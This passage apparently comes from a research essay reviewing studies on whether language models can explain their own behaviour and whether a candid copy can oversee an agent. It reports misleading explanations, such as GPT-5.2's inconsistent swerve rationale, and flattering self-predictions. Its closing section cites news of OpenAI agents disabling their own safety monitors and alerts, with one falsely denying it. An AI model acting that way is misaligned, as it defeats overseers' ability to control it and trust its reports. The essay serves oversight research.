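Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found the largest advantage for self-reports in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and recorded how its answers changed without the hint. They then trained models to predict those changes. Qwen predicted them exactly 83.4% of the time, up from 8.9% before training, compared with 58.1% for the trained Llama-3.1-8B. In another test, the models predicted how Qwen's answer would change if the researchers replaced some of its activations with those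 from a different prompt. Qwen was right 64% of the time and Llama 54%.

Close relatives of a model can describe its internal features about as well as the model itself can. Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to describe what individual features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76 out of 100, an earlier Llama of the same size and a version trained for chat both scored 77, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. A Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 64, or 74 if the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. This suggests that an overseer keeps most of the advantage of being a copy even after some retraining.

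It also suggests that the advantage comes from similarity, not from any special view a model has of itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this objection and concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show they are aware of how they process information.

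A model that explains itself has an obvious advantage in the hint test. Qwen can work out what it would answer without the hint, while Llama has to guess. But the copy's advantage in this test is on a question that a developer could answer more simply by running Qwen again without the hint.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a smaller advantage in 18 models without giving them any special training. Each model made a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained it. Another model then predicted how the first would judge a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

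gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 82.5%, for example, the gain is 0.3. Replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer lowered the gain by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family.

Some explanations were misleading even though these tasks gave the models no clear reason to hide anything. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 declined to swerve a car in a moral dilemma and explained that it would not take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes of the people at risk.

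Other tests found no advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour that arises in ordinary use. For instance, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers collected thousands of such cases and trained models to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour.

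Researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict Qwen's behaviour from the same 23,944 examples, and did the same for Llama's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. The test resembles a confession because the model predicting itself answered directly after its own transcript and could use the activations it computed from that text.

Karvonen and colleagues used the same two models as the hint study and are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile. Another possibility is that a model must learn its general habits from examples before it can use any inside knowledge, and that learning them takes more data when the behaviour is varied.

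Claude Opus 4.8 also had three tools for reading the target model's activations, including activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders. None improved its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but their output almost never included a statement that one caused the other. So a copy with all the agent's activations may still be unable to say why the agent acted as it did.

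The results are even worse when models predict their behaviour in advance. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and compared the predictions with measured rates. Predictions based on a description of the situation had a correlation of only 0.04 with behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but it was slightly higher, at 0.28, when they answered the same question about capable AI agents in general.

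An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, also predicted the models' behaviour from their past results better than the models did themselves from the same information, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19. The only consistent effect of asking a model about itself was to make its answers more flattering. Larger models were better at predicting AI behaviour in general, but no better at identifying what was particular to them.

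A model may also appear to report on itself successfully without using any inside knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well or better. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports that models were no better than other models at judging the randomness setting used to generate their own text.

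*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. A model's advantage is clearest when it has been trained on a narrow question that it can answer by repeating its own computation. For varied behaviour, a capable outsider with the same transcript seems to do about as well. None of these experiments tests a model that has deliberately hidden something it knows, though a copy's knowledge should matter most in that case.

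### Keeping a candid copy close to the agent

Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Suppose an agent answers A when a question contains a hint and B when it doesn't. A developer trains a copy to say that the hint affects its answer, but the training also makes the copy answer B in both cases. The copy's explanation is now wrong about itself, though still correct about the original agent.

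Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested which of the two a retrained model describes. They trained models to explain how a hint or a system prompt affected their answers, and added a penalty for changes in behaviour:

loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last term measures how far the retrained model's answer probabilities have moved from the original's.

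With the penalty, the retrained model's explanations came to follow its own behaviour, although all the training examples described the original model. When the correct explanations for the two models differed, the retrained model gave the one that was correct for itself 79%, 82% and 63% of the time in three sets of tests. Without the penalty, the retrained model's behaviour drifted further, and its explanations fitted the original model better than they fitted the retrained one. Replacing activations also changed answers and explanations together more consistently in the model trained with the penalty, which suggests that it uses some of the same internal processing for both.

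Guo and colleagues welcome this result because developers would not have to collect new explanations every time a model changes. But it is a drawback if the retrained model oversees the original agent, because where the two behave differently, the overseer tends to describe what it would have done itself. A developer can avoid this by also using the retrained model as the agent, as OpenAI does with confessions, or by keeping the two models' behaviour nearly identical.

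Keeping the copy nearly identical to the agent seems feasible. Karvonen and colleagues added a similar penalty for 1% of training examples, and the model's behaviour outside the follow-up questions changed about as little as when engineers compress a model's weights from 16 bits to 4. The penalty didn't make the model's predictions more accurate, but it would let a developer add such training at the end with little effect on the agent's normal work. Neither study tested whether a copy keeps its knowledge of a secret it was previously determined to hide.

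### Honest confusion and a false denial

Most of the failed confessions in OpenAI's tests happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Barak and colleagues found that models confess more reliably when the misbehaviour is intentional, so confessions should work best for deliberate concealment. But a copy that reviews the agent's work is likely to misread the same instructions and overlook the same mistakes, and making it more honest doesn't help with that.

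An honest model may also leave out something important because nobody asked about it. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a confession's fixed format may miss problems developers didn't anticipate, which a chain of thought might reveal. The wording of a question matters too. The retrained GPT-4.1 nearly always admitted to a hidden objective but scored only 0.32 and 0.55 on two questions about harm. Li, Phuong and Tan give two possible reasons: some of the objectives were undesirable without being clearly harmful, and earlier training may have made the model reluctant to describe itself as harmful.

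ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a false denial by one of its agents. The agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, removed its safety monitor while copying code from another project, then told the human programmer that it had not, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Three days earlier, an agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol had switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system, after being told not to send messages on the workplace chat app.

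OpenAI has not yet determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring. The denial could have been a lie, or the agent might have copied the code without noticing that the monitor was gone. A developer could confirm that the monitor was missing by comparing the code before and after. To find out whether the agent knew, she could replay the run and question a copy at the moment of the denial, but the copy might repeat the denial.
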